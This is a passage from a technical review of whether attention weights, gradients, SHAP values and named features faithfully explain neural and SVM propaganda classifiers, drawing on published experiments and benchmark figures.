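In the third check, a simple diagnostic model looks at each word separately and combines the words using weights that someone else supplies. If the recurrent network's weights mark informative words, they should help this model. The fourth check trains a complete new network, called an adversary, to imitate the original's outputs with different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

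loss = TVD(outputs) − λ · KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

When there are two labels, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in probability. KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

The adversaries partly succeeded. For film reviews, one had an F1 of 0.906 and outputs within 0.014 of the original's on average, while its weights had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original weights. So networks with quite different weights can produce nearly the same outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that for most tasks the outputs drifted further as the weights diverged, and that the text-by-text search had made the weights seem much easier to change than they are. The film sentences were again an exception, because their weights could change almost freely.

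They then gave the diagnostic model four kinds of weights, with these F1 scores:

| Weights for the diagnostic model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

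The recurrent network's attention weights did better than equal weights in every case, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training carry some real information about which words matter for the task.

That is a weaker claim than faithfulness. Weights copied from human highlights would probably help the diagnostic model too, even though the recurrent network never used them. The bottom row also supports the other side, because the adversary behind the film review score of 0.700 had an F1 of 0.905 itself. A network can therefore classify well while its weights point to unhelpful words, and an editor who sees only the heatmap cannot tell whether it came from such a network.

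Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary experiment and found it hard to interpret. An adversary that copies the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, will tend to use the same patterns in the data, which limits how much it can differ from the original. Without knowing which words are good reasons for a label, we also can't tell whether different attention weights are a second valid explanation or a misleading one.

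How easily attention weights can be swapped also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same procedure failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Flagging propaganda is two-label classification, the type of task where swapping is easiest.

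### A convincing highlight in the wrong place

Unlike these experiments, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) asked people what they thought of the highlights. It also measured faithfulness on the same network. The task was to decide how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the word "respect" shows that the feeling is positive. Human annotators had marked such words in two collections of texts.

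Zhong and colleagues trained the network to classify and also to place its attention weights on the marked words. To test faithfulness, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and treated the word whose replacement lowered the network's confidence most as the most influential. They then ranked the words from largest to smallest attention weight and counted how many they had to look at before reaching the most influential word. They also added up the attention weights of the words ranked above it. With a random ranking, this sum would be about 0.5.

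In one collection of sentences saying that something is good or bad for something else, ordinary attention was worse than chance at identifying the most influential word. When the prediction was right, a search from the highest attention weight down took 8.5 checks on average to find that word, and the words ranked above it held 0.78 of the weight. For "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the ordinary network emphasised "Medicare", while the one trained on human highlights emphasised "hurt". That training reduced the search to 2.0 checks, and 100 highlighted examples were nearly enough to reach this level.

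On the other collection, the MPQA corpus of news texts, training on highlights raised the network's accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% when it only had to choose between positive, neutral and negative. Crowd workers judged its heatmaps sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for ordinary attention, and when they preferred one of the two, it was usually the trained one. Yet the trained heatmaps were worse than chance at locating the word that most influenced the network. Finding that word meant checking 17 words on average, in order of attention weight, and the words ranked above it held 0.69 of the weight.

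Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the length of the marked passages, which average fewer than two words in the first collection and more than four in MPQA. The longer MPQA passages include words the network may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The spans in the PTC corpus are longer still, averaging 47 characters, or perhaps eight words. Training a propaganda classifier's attention on those spans could therefore produce heatmaps that match the annotators' marks well but show little about what the classifier relied on.

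### Words that count against the flag

As the three-sentence example showed, an attention weight doesn't indicate whether a word counted for or against the label. Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test to measure how often the word with the largest weight counted against the predicted label. The test removes that word and checks the label's probability. If the probability rises, the word counted against the label, and the explanation fails for that text. In their experiments, the network classified a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. The phrases push the prediction in opposite directions, but attention can only give both of them positive weights.

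The test covered text classifiers and networks that answer questions about images. The table lists the share of failures for the raw weights and for three ways of combining them with the gradient.

| Score for each word or image region | Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient only | 15% | 7% | 25% |
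| Weight × sign of gradient only | 16% | 18% | 27% |

For almost a third of the restaurant reviews, the word with the darkest colour in an attention heatmap was evidence against the label. The test counts any rise in probability, however small, so some failures may be trivial, but they still matter to a reader who assumes that a highlighted word explains the label. Multiplying the attention weights by the gradient removes most of these failures. Deletion scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the problem at all. Liu and colleagues think this is because these scores remove many words at once, which hides one wrong word at the top of the ranking.

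The gradient does not undo the mixing, though. With the mixed hidden states in the example above, w·h is about 2 for every word, so weight times gradient would still rank "stupid" first under weights A and "Washington" first under weights B.

### Repairing the weights

If mixing is the cause, the network should keep more of each word in its own hidden state. Tutek and Šnajder tried this with extra training objectives at the level of words. One penalises the distance between a word's vector eₜ and its hidden state hₜ:

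penalty = (δ/T) Σ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The other objective hides 15% of the words and trains the network to guess them, so that the hidden states have to retain information about individual words.

After this training, the network's output depended much more on the attention weights. For film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary network and by 43.3 points in the one with the distance penalty. Before shuffling, the network with the penalty scored only 1.2 points lower (87.1 against 88.3). Tutek and Šnajder treat this sensitivity as a good sign, because fewer alternative heatmaps can then produce the same output. They don't claim that the repaired weights are fully faithful. In a preliminary test with more recurrent layers, the ordinary network became less sensitive to its weights and the repairs often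 helped less.

Chrysostomou and Aletras repaired the summary instead. They gave every word in the vocabulary a score that doesn't depend on context, and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

s = Σ αₜ · scoreₜ · hₜ

In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each vocabulary word. To score a word, the program multiplies the word's vector by this number and adds up the entries. "Petty" therefore gets the same score in every sentence, as it would in a classifier that only counts words. Accuracy stayed about the same.

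The result was tested by deleting words from the text, most important first, until the label changed. The table shows the average share of words deleted, over five datasets. The first network processes each word separately, the second combines neighbouring words, and the rest can combine information from the whole text.

| Network | Attention weight | Weight × gradient | Weight × gradient, with word scores |
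|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 41% | 17% | 15% |
| Neighbouring words | 45% | 27% | 16% |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 57% | 43% | 16% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| BERT with an added attention step | 59% | 52% | 29% |

The first two columns confirm that attention is a worse guide when there is more mixing, and the last column suggests that the word scores largely fix this. For hospital notes, they cut the number of words that had to be deleted to change the label from about 220 to 44. But this improvement depends on using the gradient. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by the raw weights and deleted only the top one, the label changed less often with the word scores than without them.

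They also compared their method with attribution methods that don't use attention. One deletes each word in turn, one multiplies the gradient by the input, and one is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Weight times gradient with the word scores needed fewer deletions in 40 of 50 comparisons and about the same number in five. For BERT on film reviews, it had to delete 7% of the words, against 23% for deleting each word in turn and 43% for integrated gradients.

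The comparison is uneven because it used the attribution methods on the original networks and attention on the repaired ones. Most of the attribution methods also needed fewer deletions on the repaired networks, so part of attention's advantage comes from those networks being easier to explain. An editor whose classifier is already running would have to retrain it to add the word scores, but could use the attribution methods on it as it is.

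### Transformers

The 2019 experiments did not cover transformers such as BERT, but these have many attention layers, so there is little reason to expect their weights to be easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all explanation methods failed their test more often when a text classifier had more layers. Weight times gradient did worse on transformers, though the transformers they tested answered questions about images.

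Recent methods use attention as raw material for an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* combines the weights with Shapley values. These come from game theory and are also the basis of SHAP. They divide a total among players according to how much each adds to every possible group of the others. Attention weights alone provably cannot be Shapley values. The method therefore multiplies each weight by its gradient for the predicted label, keeps only gradients that favour the label, and averages over all layers and heads. Call the result for word i mᵢ. In the simplest version, the value of a group of words S is

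v(S) = Σ mᵢ, for the words i in S

A word then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is just mᵢ. The game theory changes nothing here, and the useful information comes mainly from the gradient. The paper also presents more elaborate versions and concludes that, overall, attention can be a useful input to such frameworks. Its caveat is that the values explain the simplified game and are faithful to the transformer only as far as the game resembles it. Because the method discards unfavourable gradients, a word that counted against the flag looks the same as a word that didn't matter.

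Mihaila's small network, which learns from human highlights how to turn BERT's attention weights into word scores, also did well on tasks it had not seen in training. Its scores matched human highlights with an F1 of 39.8 for film sentiment and 46.8 for ungrammatical sentences, compared with 35.0 and 35.6 for the best competing methods. The patterns that mark an important word therefore carry over between tasks to some extent, so a propaganda classifier might not need many highlighted examples of its own.

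Mihaila objects to deletion tests partly because a transformer can make up for a missing word by other routes, but a match with human highlights still measures only plausibility. The training examples and test cases include only sentences that BERT classified correctly, whereas an editor most needs an explanation when the flag is wrong. The small network always marks at least one word, even if none scores above its threshold.

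### The highlight beside a flagged sentence

Attention heatmaps are poorly suited to single sentences. In the 2019 experiments, the closest match is a set of film sentences averaging about 19 words. On these, equal attention weights worked almost as well as learned ones, and adversaries could change the weights almost freely. A developer who wants to colour the words of a flagged sentence should first retrain the classifier with equal weights. If F1 barely changes, the heatmap shows a part of the network that hardly affects the flags.

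Attention weights are easier to defend when they are assigned to the sentences of a whole article. Serrano and Smith found that the largest weight nearly always mattered more than a random one, so an editor with 40 sentences to check can reasonably start with the top sentence. But removing that sentence seldom changed the label, so "start reading here" is a fair caption for it, while "flagged because of this sentence" usually claims too much.

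If the display is meant to show why the classifier flagged the sentence, weight times gradient is a better score than the weight alone, with one colour for words that pushed towards the flag and another for words that pushed against it. The software can also report the effect of deleting words, for example "without 'stupid and petty', the score falls from 0.90 to 0.86". The editor can then see that the insult hardly mattered, which no attention heatmap can show. Hase and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar fragments still applies.

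Tutek and Šnajder cite work showing that a network can learn to produce misleading attention weights while staying accurate. An auditor checking another company's propaganda classifier would therefore do better to run deletion tests independently than to rely on the company's heatmaps.

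## Do named features show what the classifier relied on?

A deletion test estimates how much a word mattered to a neural network. No estimate is needed for a classifier that adds up one contribution per feature, like the logistic regression in the example about the cowards, because each contribution is known exactly. Defenders of named features therefore call explanations based on them faithful by construction.

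Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified, and point out that researchers once made the same claim for attention. Whether named features show what the classifier relied on depends on the calculation that connects the features to the flag, and on whether the explanation reports that calculation.

The claim holds for linear scores and also for generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve:

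z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A curve for position could be high for the first few sentences, flat in the middle and high again at the end, which a single weight cannot express. A developer can plot each curve and read a feature's contribution from the curve's height at the sentence's value for that feature. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls these plots "an exact description of how GAMs compute a prediction".

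Exactness is less helpful when features interact. Suppose a hostile question should count for more than hostility and a question do separately, so the model includes the term 2qn, where q is 1 for questions and n is negative sentiment. This term can also be written as 2q(n − 0.1) + 0.2q, which gives questions some credit of their own. Both versions give the same predictions. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes this ambiguity as a well-known problem, which researchers solve by adding a rule for dividing the credit.

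### What Yu and colleagues' chart describes

Yu and colleagues explain flags with covariances calculated from the annotators' labels, not from the SVM. The chart of these covariances would stay the same if the SVM were replaced with a program that flags every third sentence. The chart describes propaganda in the corpus, but a reader would take "flagged because of its position" as a description of the classifier.

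Yu and colleagues also tested the classifier itself by removing the groups of features one after another and measuring F1 on the test articles.

| Features left | F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 52.55 |
| Without position | 52.45 |
| Also without similarity to the headline | 51.83 |
| Also without stance | 50.86 |
| Also without syntax | 46.87 |
| Only the article's Proppy score | 43.83 |

Of the 3,967 test sentences, 1,040 are labeled as containing propaganda, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 41.5. Syntax and sentiment account for most of the improvement over that score, and they also stand out in the chart. Position is linked to more than half of the techniques in the chart, yet removing it lowered the classifier's score by only 0.1 points. The effect of removing a feature depends on the order of removal, because the remaining features may partly replace it. Still, an explanation that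 cites position would probably name a cue the classifier hardly needed. An explanation based on the chart would also omit the direction of each link, because the chart shows absolute values.

The SVM's kernel makes it harder to determine how much each feature contributes. For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and a support vector has standardised values of 1 for both negative sentiment and earliness. Lowering a sentence's negative sentiment from 1 to −1 reduces the exponential from 1 to 0.14 if the sentence is early (earliness 1), and from 0.14 to 0.02 if it is late (earliness −1). The drop is 0.86 in the early sentence and 0.12 in the late one, so no single number describes sentiment's contribution.

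Yu and colleagues tried much smaller values of γ, however. With γ = 0.001, the two changes are 0.00399 and 0.00398, which are practically equal. This is because exp(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small. SVM training also makes the products αⱼyⱼ add up to zero, so the formula reduces to

score(x) ≈ b′ + w · x, where w = 2γ Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ xⱼ

Here b′ is a new constant and w is a list with one signed weight for each feature. If the SVM receives standardised features, the average squared distance between two sentences is 2 × 44 = 88. Multiplied by γ, this is about 0.09, which is small enough for the approximation to work, but it fails for unusual sentences. If a phrase type occurs in one sentence in 1,000, its standardised value in that sentence is about 32, which alone makes the squared distance about 1,000. The exponential is then 0.37, but the approximation gives 0.

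So the SVM's own weights would have explained most flags fairly faithfully, and Yu and colleagues could have published them instead of the covariances. Another solution is to use a linear classifier from the start. Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Proppy*, when they built the article classifier whose score Yu and colleagues use. Their maximum entropy classifier, a form of logistic regression, did about as well as SVMs with a linear kernel, and SVMs with an RBF kernel did much worse.

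Neither solution helps with the version of the SVM that Yu and colleagues built to beat earlier systems. That version also uses the sentence's Sentence-BERT vector, a list of hundreds of unnamed numbers. Adding the stance features to this vector made the results worse, so the best version left them out. A list of named contributions would still be correct for that classifier but would omit much of what it used.

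### Features that come from other models

Even without the vector, an editor can calculate only one of the 44 features by hand, the sentence's position. Other programs, including a BERT model fine-tuned to detect stance, produce the rest. An editor who asks why the classifier flagged a sentence may learn that the sentence disagrees with the headline, but the only explanation for that judgment is that BERT produced a high number.

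Defenders of named features can reply that developers can audit each part separately. They can compare the stance scores with stance labels from people, whereas nobody can label the correct value for the 217th entry of a sentence vector. Readers can also check the stance by reading the headline and the sentence. This reply is good if the audit uses news articles. A sentiment tool that relies on word ratings will probably score "shelling killed two soldiers" as very negative, so an explanation could cite "negative wording" in ordinary war reporting.

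The audit is harder for the Proppy score because no one has labelled what the score should be. Proppy was trained on outlet labels, and the collection that Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues published includes 1,638 articles from Freedom Outpost, the largest source of the PTC corpus. If the version Yu and colleagues used was trained on this collection, a high score may partly reflect a resemblance to Freedom Outpost's writing.

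### Two features with the same signal

Some of Yu and colleagues' features are redundant. The probabilities that a sentence is related and unrelated to the headline always add up to 1. Suppose a linear classifier gives them weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Adding 5 × (related + unrelated − 1) to the score adds zero for every sentence, so weights of 5.4 and 4.6, with a constant lower by 5, produce the same flags. The table shows the contributions for a sentence whose probability of being related is 0.9, when the average is 0.7.

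| Weights | Contribution of "related" | Contribution of "unrelated" | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and −0.4 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| 5.4 and 4.6 | +1.08 | −0.92 | +0.16 |

Attention weights can shift between similar hidden states for the same reason, but here each row of the table is exact for the classifier with those weights. The reader still cannot infer that relatedness is a strong sign of propaganda, since another training run might produce the weights in the first row.

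One simple remedy is to report the whole group as one cue, "fits the headline: +0.16", which is the same in both rows. Another is to penalise large weights during training, as SVMs and most logistic regression software do, which favours the first row. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) penalised correlation between the features' contributions in additive models. In one test, the target depended on one feature and a second feature was an exact copy of it. Without the penalty, the model used both. With a strong enough penalty, it chose one of the two at random, and a moderate penalty removed the overlap without making the predictions worse. When the second feature was only 90% correlated with the first, the model chose the right one more often.

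In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a limit on feature rankings and checked the proof with the program Lean. If some features carry the same signal, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Equally good training runs can produce one model that relies more on feature A and another that relies more on feature B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it isn't stable. The only way to keep the ranking both faithful and stable is to leave A and B tied, which makes it incomplete.

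Caraker and colleagues found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. It is especially likely in gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. According to Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, a feature that happens to get into an early tree keeps a small advantage over its near-copies in all the later ones, so importance concentrates on an arbitrary member of the group. On a breast cancer dataset, the stability of the SHAP rankings across repeated runs was 0.376 for the usual single best model and 0.925 when SHAP values were averaged over a set of independently trained models.

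Averaged SHAP values describe the whole set of models, but an editor wants to know about the model that raised the flag. If a single model makes the decision, the averaged explanation may highlight a cue that this model barely used. The mismatch disappears if all the models vote by averaging their scores, because the averaged SHAP values then add up to the averaged score.

Rudin suspects that instability is a side effect of having many models that predict almost equally well, and regards it as a strength of readable models because an expert can choose the one whose cues make the most sense, often without losing accuracy. For propaganda, an expert could prefer a count of insults to a sentiment score, since readers can check insults more easily. The choice needs an expert because different training methods can produce additive models that are equally accurate but contradict each other, as Chang,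 Tan and colleagues found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) avoids the choice by measuring a feature's importance across all the nearly equally good models. This measure is more useful for learning which cues matter for detecting propaganda than for explaining why one classifier flagged one sentence.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to propaganda

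Overlap can also mislead when the classifier has only one best set of weights. Suppose a sentence's negativity is the sum of two parts, the effect of propaganda and the grimness of the subject, and that grim subjects attract no more propaganda than cheerful ones. The best score is then

score = negativity − grimness

because the subtraction leaves only the effect of propaganda. Take a sentence with average wording (negativity 0) in an article on a cheerful subject (grimness −1). Its score is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the whole contribution comes from the subject. An explanation would read "flagged because the subject is cheerful", although cheerful subjects are not a sign of propaganda.

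*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives mathematical examples of such features, called suppressor variables, and reports that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign them importance. Deletion tests do too, since the classifier gets worse without the feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the notion that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion is right if the reader wants to learn what propaganda looks like, but too strong if the question is what the classifier calculated, because the subtraction did decide the flag.

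Haufe and colleagues want an explanation to give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. By this standard, Yu and colleagues' chart does better than a list of contributions, because the covariance between grimness and propaganda would be zero. One remedy Haufe and colleagues recommend is to relate each feature separately to the fitted model's output. For propaganda, this would mean calculating each feature's covariance with the SVM's score instead of the annotators' labels, and keeping the sign. The result would describe the classifier and leave out suppressors, but an editor could not use it to predict how a rewrite would change the score.

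### Punctuation and the war in Ukraine

In *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) compared the cues people notice with those classifiers use, before building the combined classifier with 300 unnamed features. They collected articles from five websites that appeared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and that the rating company NewsGuard and the French agency Viginum had identified as propaganda sources. To study what people notice, they mixed 48 French articles from these sites with 47 that mentioned Russia or Ukraine from French newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*. They hid the web addresses.

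Six annotators, including the experiment's designers, answered yes or no to 11 labels for each article. They mostly agreed. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous answer, every label averaged above 0.4, which corresponds to about 70% of annotators giving the same answer. Ten labels clearly separated the propaganda sites' articles from the newspapers' articles, and annotators almost never used the eleventh, "satirical". They chose "exaggeration" and "pejorative" much more often for the propaganda sites, and "descriptive" and "adequate sources" more often for the newspapers. The articles they marked as propaganda were mainly those they also marked as fake news, pejorative or exaggerated. Eleven articles broke off at a paywall and five named their source in the text, but leaving these out did not change the main results.

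Faye and colleagues ran VAGO, a program that uses word lists to score vagueness, opinion and detail. Its opinion score had a correlation of 0.38 with the annotators' "subjective" label and −0.37 with "descriptive". Its vagueness score had a correlation of only 0.25 with "propaganda", which was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and 0.16 with "vague". The annotators used "vague" for articles with few specific facts, while 96% of VAGO's list consists of words such as "old" and "good", which have no sharp boundary. So a feature with a clear name and a transparent calculation can still measure something different from what readers think the name means.

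For the part with classifiers, Faye and colleagues used a larger collection and measured accuracy on articles they had kept out of training.

| Classifier | Input | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT (French), RoBERTa (English) | Text | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| TF-IDF with a random forest | Weighted word counts | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| CATS, a small network that uses syntax | Text | 94.6% | 95.3% |
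| XGBoost | Named features | 92.1% | not tested |

The French collection had 4,141 propaganda articles and 1,367 newspaper articles. If Faye and colleagues used all of them, a program that always answers "propaganda" would be right about 75% of the time.

XGBoost received the VAGO scores, a sentiment label, sentence length, and counts of word types and grammatical relations. Faye and colleagues explained it with SHAP. The strongest feature was the number of punctuation marks, followed by sentence length and the numbers of clauses that modify a noun, subjects, and sentences. None of these features matches anything the annotators had labelled.

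The ranking is hard to interpret because the program added up each feature over all sentences. With three punctuation marks per sentence, a 20-sentence article gets 60 and a 40-sentence article gets 120. The propaganda articles were significantly shorter, so each total partly measures length. Faye and colleagues also measured punctuation as a share of all words and marks, and it was still higher in the newspapers. Newspapers used more commas, question marks and quotation marks, while the propaganda sites used more full stops. When Faye and colleagues tried other ways of combining the sentences, accuracy was similar, so the classifier doesn't seem to need length. But totals that all grow with length are strongly correlated, and XGBoost can give high importance to one of several correlated features by chance, so punctuation might not come first if someone trained the model again.

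The CATS network's explanations looked more sensible. Faye and colleagues added up the contributions of the words in each sentence and highlighted the top sentences. In an article mocking a speech by Joe Biden in Warsaw, the top sentences included one of exaggerated praise for Vladimir Putin, one belittling Biden, and one with a racist insinuation about children in the audience. Faye and colleagues add that other sentences in the article also contain propaganda cues, which makes the selection hard to interpret.

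Faye and colleagues were suspicious of the near-perfect scores and looked at which words differed most between the two kinds of French article. The propaganda sites wrote "Kiev", while the newspapers wrote "Kyiv". The newspapers also used the names of weekdays and the word "lire" ("read"), which may come from links to other articles. A classifier can use the spelling of "Kyiv" to tell the groups apart without learning anything about rhetoric. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Faye and colleagues found these words by comparing the texts, so it remains unclear how much CamemBERT relies on them.

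### Testing on unfamiliar outlets

Testing a classifier on outlets it has never seen can reveal shortcuts that a random split of articles cannot, because a random split puts the same outlets in both training and testing. Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Truth of Varying Shades*, trained a classifier on words and short phrases to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. F1 was 0.91 on new articles from the training outlets and 0.65 on articles from other outlets. In training, satire, hoaxes and propaganda each came from a single outlet, so the classifier could identify those categories by recognizing the outlet.

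The classifier's weights were visible, and some of them look like shortcuts. "Washington" and "on Monday" pointed to trusted news, and "youtube" pointed to propaganda. Rashkin and colleagues inferred that propaganda often relies on video clips. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues checked a version of the same data and found that many propaganda entries were just titles of YouTube videos without any article. The weight on "youtube" may therefore reflect a mistake in collecting the data.

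Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues reduced the task to separating propaganda from everything else, and compared several kinds of input. One of these, NELA, is a set of 130 named features that measure properties such as sentiment, bias, moral language and complexity. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Input | Outlets seen in training | New outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 90.8 | 50.7 |
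| Sequences of three characters | 96.2 | 52.5 |
| Counts from 18 word lists | 68.7 | 61.5 |
| NELA features | 82.3 | 64.0 |

Flagging every article from new outlets would score 40, and the classifiers based on words and characters did not do much better. The named features did worse than those classifiers on familiar outlets but best on new ones. This suggests that they measure style that different propaganda outlets share, although they also lost accuracy on new outlets.

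Named features lost their advantage over character sequences when training included more outlets. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built a second collection with ten propaganda outlets, five for training and five for testing. NELA scored 47.0, words 44.8 and character sequences 64.5. With one propaganda outlet in training, NELA had scored 38.9, character sequences 35.0 and words 2.8. Named features are therefore not automatically the best protection against shortcuts. Character sequences can capture style through word endings and punctuation, but an explanation made of three-letter fragments would mean little to a reader. Adding words to all the other inputs lowered F1 from 65.6 to 53.4, so the word-based shortcuts made the classifier worse.

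### When the true reason is a bad one

An odd cue is not always a shortcut. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied product-review words whose weights look wrong. "Problems" predicts a positive review because people write "no more problems". "Fit" predicts a negative one because buyers mention it mostly when a product doesn't fit. In an experiment with 300 people, participants without help guessed the direction of such words correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. A chart of how often the word occurs in positive and negative reviews improved answers, but participants found it understandable and trustworthy only when they also saw examples.

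The punctuation cues in Faye and colleagues' classifier may reflect propaganda itself or only the house style of a few websites. Fewer quotation marks may mean fewer quoted sources, and the annotators also noticed that the propaganda articles lacked adequate sources. Training on four of the five propaganda sites and testing on the fifth would help to distinguish these explanations.

A faithful explanation can reveal that the classifier flagged a sentence for a bad reason, which defenders of named features count as a benefit. If "spells the city Kiev" appears at the top of a list of contributions, a developer can merge the spellings "Kiev" and "Kyiv", retrain the classifier and test it on other outlets. An editor who sees the same line can overrule the flag, or at least disregard it when judging the sentence.

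## Does naming the cues cost accuracy?

Rudin's rule against opaque models applies only where a readable model performs as well. On the PTC corpus, a classifier restricted to named features performs worse. Yu and colleagues compared their SVM with BERT and the Multi-Granularity Network. Da San Martino and colleagues built that network by giving BERT one output for the whole sentence and one for each word, and using one output to scale the other.

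| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 | Wrong flags per 10 propaganda sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, named features only | 40.97 | 73.27 | 52.55 | 62.6 | 10.6 |
| SVM, named features and sentence vector | 49.41 | 80.87 | 61.34 | 70.5 | 8.3 |
| BERT | 63.20 | 53.16 | 57.74 | 72.9 | 3.1 |
| Multi-Granularity Network | 60.41 | 61.58 | 60.98 | 74.3 | 4.0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision, recall and sentence counts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for propaganda sentences and one for clean ones.

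A program that flags every sentence scores 41.5, and the named features score 11 points higher. The article's Proppy score alone accounts for about two of those points. In an article with ten propaganda sentences, the named features find seven and wrongly flag about 11 clean ones, while BERT finds five and wrongly flags three. With the named features, 59% of the explanations shown to an editor would therefore be for flags that the annotators consider wrong.

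Adding the Sentence-BERT vector, whose numbers have no names, raises F1 by 8.8 points to 61.34. Yu and colleagues present the combined system as the new state of the art because it beats the Multi-Granularity Network's 60.98. They don't give a score for the sentence vector alone, so it is unclear how much the named features contribute to the total.

The SVM's lead over the neural networks is also doubtful. The two networks' scores come from the original test set of 4,265 sentences, 23.9% of them propaganda. Yu and colleagues split the same articles into 3,967 sentences, 26.2% of them propaganda, and a higher share of propaganda makes a high F1 easier to reach. The Multi-Granularity Network would score about 62.4 on the new split, more than the SVM, if the missing sentences were as hard to classify as the rest, but its score would hardly change if they were blank or obviously harmless. Either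 way, a lead of 0.36 points is too small to show which system is better.

The SVM has the higher F1 for propaganda, but the networks have the higher macro-F1. F1 for propaganda doesn't count the clean sentences that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, and the SVM wrongly flags more clean sentences than the networks do. An editor who has to check every flag would probably prefer the networks. Someone screening articles for a second reader might accept the extra flags in order to miss less propaganda.

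### Adding named features to BERT

Some of the SVM's lead over BERT may come from a difference in their decision thresholds. In *Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment levels*, Alhindi, Pfeiffer and Muresan (2019) fine-tuned BERT for a competition on an enlarged version of the PTC corpus. On development articles it had a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.61. Without changing the model, they then labelled a sentence clean only if BERT gave that label a probability above 0.80. Precision fell to 0.57, recall rose to 0.79 and F1 rose to 0.66. The SVM with the sentence vector has a similarly high recall, so BERT with a lower threshold for flagging sentences would have been a fairer comparison.

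Alhindi and colleagues also tested whether named features improve BERT. They fed BERT's output, word counts from LIWC (a program that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories), and features for question marks and quotation marks into a logistic regression. F1 stayed at 0.61 with the ordinary threshold and fell from 0.66 to 0.65 with the lower one. Adding the two neighbouring sentences on each side didn't help either. None of the additions made a statistically significant improvement, and their final system, which finished fifth of 26, used BERT alone. This result is plausible because BERT reads the whole sentence, so its output can already reflect a question mark or an angry word.

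A year later, Khosla, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *LTIatCMU at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, reported the opposite for finding propaganda spans. Adding features for syntax, meaning and emotion at the word, sentence and document levels significantly improved their BERT-based model. They built the features into the network, whereas Alhindi and colleagues combined theirs with BERT's finished output, which may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differ.

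Named features should help most when they describe something outside the sentence. Repetition is an example, since a classifier reading one sentence can't tell that a phrase occurs six times in the article. Alhindi and colleagues' final system flagged 44% of the sentences with repetition and 40% of those with doubt, compared with 71% for loaded language and 74% for flag-waving. They suggested counting how often a sentence's words appear in the article, but had no time to try it. Such a count would be easy to explain to a reader and would give BERT information it can't get from one sentence.

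The span system built by Alhindi and colleagues shows a drawback of explicit cues. It included 30 dictionary labels for words, such as "offensive", "vulgar" and "ethnic slur". Its precision on the test set, 0.32, was the highest of all the teams, but its recall, 0.08, was the lowest of the top seven. The researchers think the dictionary labels may be responsible for both. A slur in the dictionary is strong evidence of propaganda, but most propaganda contains no such word.

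### When the classifier must name the technique

Choosing among 18 techniques is much harder than deciding whether a sentence contains any. Yu and colleagues trained a version of their classifier to identify the technique, using the named features and the sentence vector, and report a weighted F1 of 42.88. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes in proportion to their size, and 2,927 of the 3,967 test sentences belong to the class "no propaganda". A program that never flagged anything would score 62.7. The classifier's average F1 over the 18 techniques alone is about 15.

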